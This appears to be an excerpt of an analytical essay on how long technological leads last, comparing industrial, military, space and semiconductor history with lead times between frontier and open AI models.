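Britain was the first country to industrialise, and for decades it tried to stop other countries from copying its technology. Skilled craftsmen could not legally emigrate until 1824, and the government restricted exports of machinery until 1843. People evaded the restrictions almost immediately. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run a cotton mill as an apprentice, sailed to the United States in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory.

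Paul Bairoch (1982), in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980*, estimated each country's share of world manufacturing output.

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% |

Britain stayed ahead of every other industrial country for about a century from the 1780s. It lost the lead in total output partly because its rivals had more people. The United States passed Britain in manufacturing output per person only between 1900 and 1913, and Germany was still about a quarter behind Britain in 1913.

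William Baumol reported in 1986 that 16 industrial countries had converged strongly since 1870, with the poorer ones growing faster. DeLong replied that Baumol had chosen countries that were rich by 1979, so any that started poor must have caught up to be on the list. When DeLong chose countries that had looked promising in 1870, including Argentina, Chile and Portugal, most of the convergence disappeared. Baumol's sample makes catching up look more automatic than it was, although several industrial countries did catch up with Britain.

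### Why the gap with poorer countries lasted

Between 1870 and 1990, average income in the richest country rose from about nine times that in the poorest to about 45 times, according to Lant Pritchett's *Divergence, Big Time* (1997). The 1870 figure is based partly on an estimate of the lowest income on which a population could survive, because many poor countries have no records from that time.

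One reason is that new technology took a long time to reach poorer countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 166 countries began to use 15 technologies from the previous two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay was more than a century for steamships and motor ships, but less than twenty years for personal computers and mobile phones. Comin and Hobijn calculated that differences in adoption explain at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries.

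Adoption delays cannot be the whole explanation, because incomes diverged even as the delays got shorter. Comin and Martí Mestieri found in a later study that poor countries had begun to adopt new technologies sooner, but had fallen further behind rich countries in how intensively they used them. A country counts as having adopted telephones once a few offices have them, long before most homes do. The widening gap in use accounted for most of the divergence in incomes during the twentieth century.

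Cotton mills show how hard it could be to use a technology well, even when anyone could buy it. Mills in India, China and Japan bought much the same machines as mills in Britain. But Gregory Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, calculated that in 1910 one mill worker in New England did as much work as almost six in those countries. Economists still argue about whether management, training, health or working habits explain this gap.

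Copying the leader's technology wasn't profitable everywhere. The spinning jenny, an early British machine for making yarn, saved labor, so it made sense where wages were high. Robert Allen (2009) estimated that buying a jenny in the 1780s earned a yearly return of about 38 percent in England and 2.5 percent in France, but lost money in India. The countries that caught up with Britain often had relatively high wages, good schools, or governments that built railways and protected new industries. They could also improve imported technology instead of only operating it. Many poorer countries had few of these advantages, and colonial governments rarely tried to provide them.

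Since then, poor countries have started to catch up, though slowly. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) found that income gaps were widening by about 0.5 percent a year around 1990 but closing by about 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. At that rate, half of a gap would close in about a century. The catch-up may also have been temporary. The World Bank reported in January 2025 that developing countries other than China and India had grown more slowly per person than rich countries since 2014.

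### Weapons and space

Governments can catch up much faster when they give a project top priority. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the years in which up to ten countries obtained nuclear bombs, long-range missiles, satellites and other strategic technologies. The next table gives more exact dates for some of these races and adds the Moon landing.

| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
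|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage fusion bomb | US, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | US, February 1962 | 10 months |
| Person on the Moon | US, July 1969 | Nobody yet | Over 57 years |

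The gap between the American and Soviet fusion bombs depends on what counts as a fusion bomb. Bostrom dates the Soviet bomb to 1953, which makes the gap nine months, but the device tested that year got only some of its energy from fusion and most from fission. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage design, which allows almost unlimited explosive power, in 1955. The American device of 1952 had two stages but was the size of a small building, so it wasn't a usable weapon.

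Followers sometimes moved faster than the leader had. The United States took more than seven years to get from a fission bomb to a two-stage fusion bomb, while China took less than three and overtook France. Knowing that a design works can save a follower years of exploring alternatives.

Spies also helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed its design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was close to a copy. The Soviet Union still needed four years of all-out effort after August 1945, partly because it had to find uranium and build reactors. In July 1948, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, four years later than it actually came, so a leader can badly overestimate its lead.

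Bostrom used these races to ask whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others. He expected the nearest rival to be between a few months and a few years behind. If AI went from human level to far above it within days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the next had begun. If the transition took decades, several projects would go through it together, and none would have an overwhelming lead. The outcome therefore depends on how long the lag is compared with the transition, and the races provide evidence only about the lag.

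### AI models

The lead in AI has usually lasted weeks. The lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the typical leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Before that, no model was clearly better than OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a year after its release in March 2023.

The frequent changes in the lead show that several developers were close together, but they don't establish exactly who was ahead at each point. With scores rising by about 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is worth only two points. An index built from benchmarks can easily be wrong by that much, so some of the changes may be measurement error. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson noted that when more firms compete, the best one tends to be less far ahead of the second best but further ahead of the average.

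Another way to measure a lead is to compare the best models with the best open models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of about three months, but the difference is too small to show that the lag is growing. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

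If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, a model seven months behind the leader can handle tasks only about 30 percent as long. These lags can therefore mean large gaps in capability, though they are short by the standards of most industries.

Judging by individual models, imitation seems to have sped up. Meta released an open model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2022, two years after OpenAI described the original. Meta's first open model to match GPT-4 came out in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 did. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1. These three hand-picked cases don't prove a trend, but they fit the faster entry that Agarwal and Gort found in other industries.

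A country can keep a lead while its companies keep overtaking one another. Epoch reported in January 2026 that US developers had made every leading model on its index since 2023. Chinese models were behind by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. US controls on chip exports and larger American investment probably both contributed to the lag, but we can't tell from its size alone how much each contributed.

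### Leads that lasted

ASML is a clear modern case of a company that others have been unable to copy. In 2010 it shipped the first early version of its machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography. No other company has sold one since, though Nikon and Canon, which had once led the market for chip-printing machines, also worked on the technology.

A rival to ASML would need much more than the plans for its machine. The machine makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second. Almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass lenses, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use extraordinarily smooth mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes. ASML spent more than 6 billion euros over 17 years developing the technology, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research. A newcomer would have to recreate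 the skills of many suppliers and then persuade chipmakers to risk billions on an unproven machine.

The lead may not be permanent. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the project will produce its first working chips roughly a decade after extreme ultraviolet machines were first used in mass production, even with the former ASML engineers' help.

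Chinese potters made porcelain for about a thousand years before Europeans worked out how to do it, in Saxony in 1708. Buyers could examine the finished product but couldn't tell from it which clay to use or how hot to fire it. The Saxon factory at Meissen tried to keep the method secret too, but its workers could leave, and some of them helped a rival factory open in Vienna in 1718.

Both leads depended on knowledge that followers couldn't get from the product or from a written description. This is also why imitation was so expensive for some of the products in Mansfield's sample. ASML's knowledge has stayed hard to copy even as employees leave, because it is spread across thousands of people at many companies. But ASML also depends on its partners, which limits what it can do with its lead, since Zeiss could stop supplying mirrors. Hanson listed this kind of mutual dependence among the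 factors that keep one winner from taking everything.

A long lead doesn't prove that a technology is hard to copy. The United States kept its lead in landing people on the Moon because the Soviet Union gave up its programme in the 1970s, after its giant rocket had failed four times, and for decades nobody else thought a landing was worth the cost.

AI models have had little of ASML's protection, because rivals can learn from published methods and from the models' answers, and can run a stolen model on their own chips. Getting enough chips is harder than copying a method, so AI developers with much more computing power than their rivals may stay ahead longer than those with only a better method.

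### Limits of the evidence

Historians tend to study races in which both sides were trying hard, which makes leads look short. In a less famous case, the United States had a stealth aircraft in service in 1983, and China and Russia took more than thirty years to follow. But lists of lasting successes, like the 25 brands, exaggerate how long leaders survive. No one has drawn a random sample of technological leads, so an overall average would mean little.

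The lags between AI models also depend on when developers choose to release them, so public data measure the gap between products better than the gap between laboratories. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it seven months later. If a competitor had released an equally good model in March 2023, right after training it, the two companies would have looked level, although OpenAI could have been up to seven months ahead. METR's review of Anthropic's unreleased models shows that outsiders can still miss a lot. Public data can also overstate a lead, because followers may have unreleased models too.

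The most important limit of this evidence is that none of these leaders had a technology that sped up its own improvement without more people or equipment. British machines helped to build better machines, but British industry also needed more workers, coal and capital to grow. The AI developers in Epoch's count relied on human researchers and fast-growing budgets. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group has automated AI research. If so, the short leads of the past would be a poor guide to future ones.

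Even a steady lag of four months isn't enough to determine how quickly followers could copy a leader that began to accelerate. If open-model developers did no research of their own, they would have to copy at a rate of 3 per year (the c in the copying model) to stay four months behind. If their own research gave them half the leader's growth rate, a copying rate of 1.5 per year would produce the same lag. At the slower rate, an accelerating leader would start to pull away sooner. The copying rate could also fall during the acceleration if the leader kept its best models for internal use.
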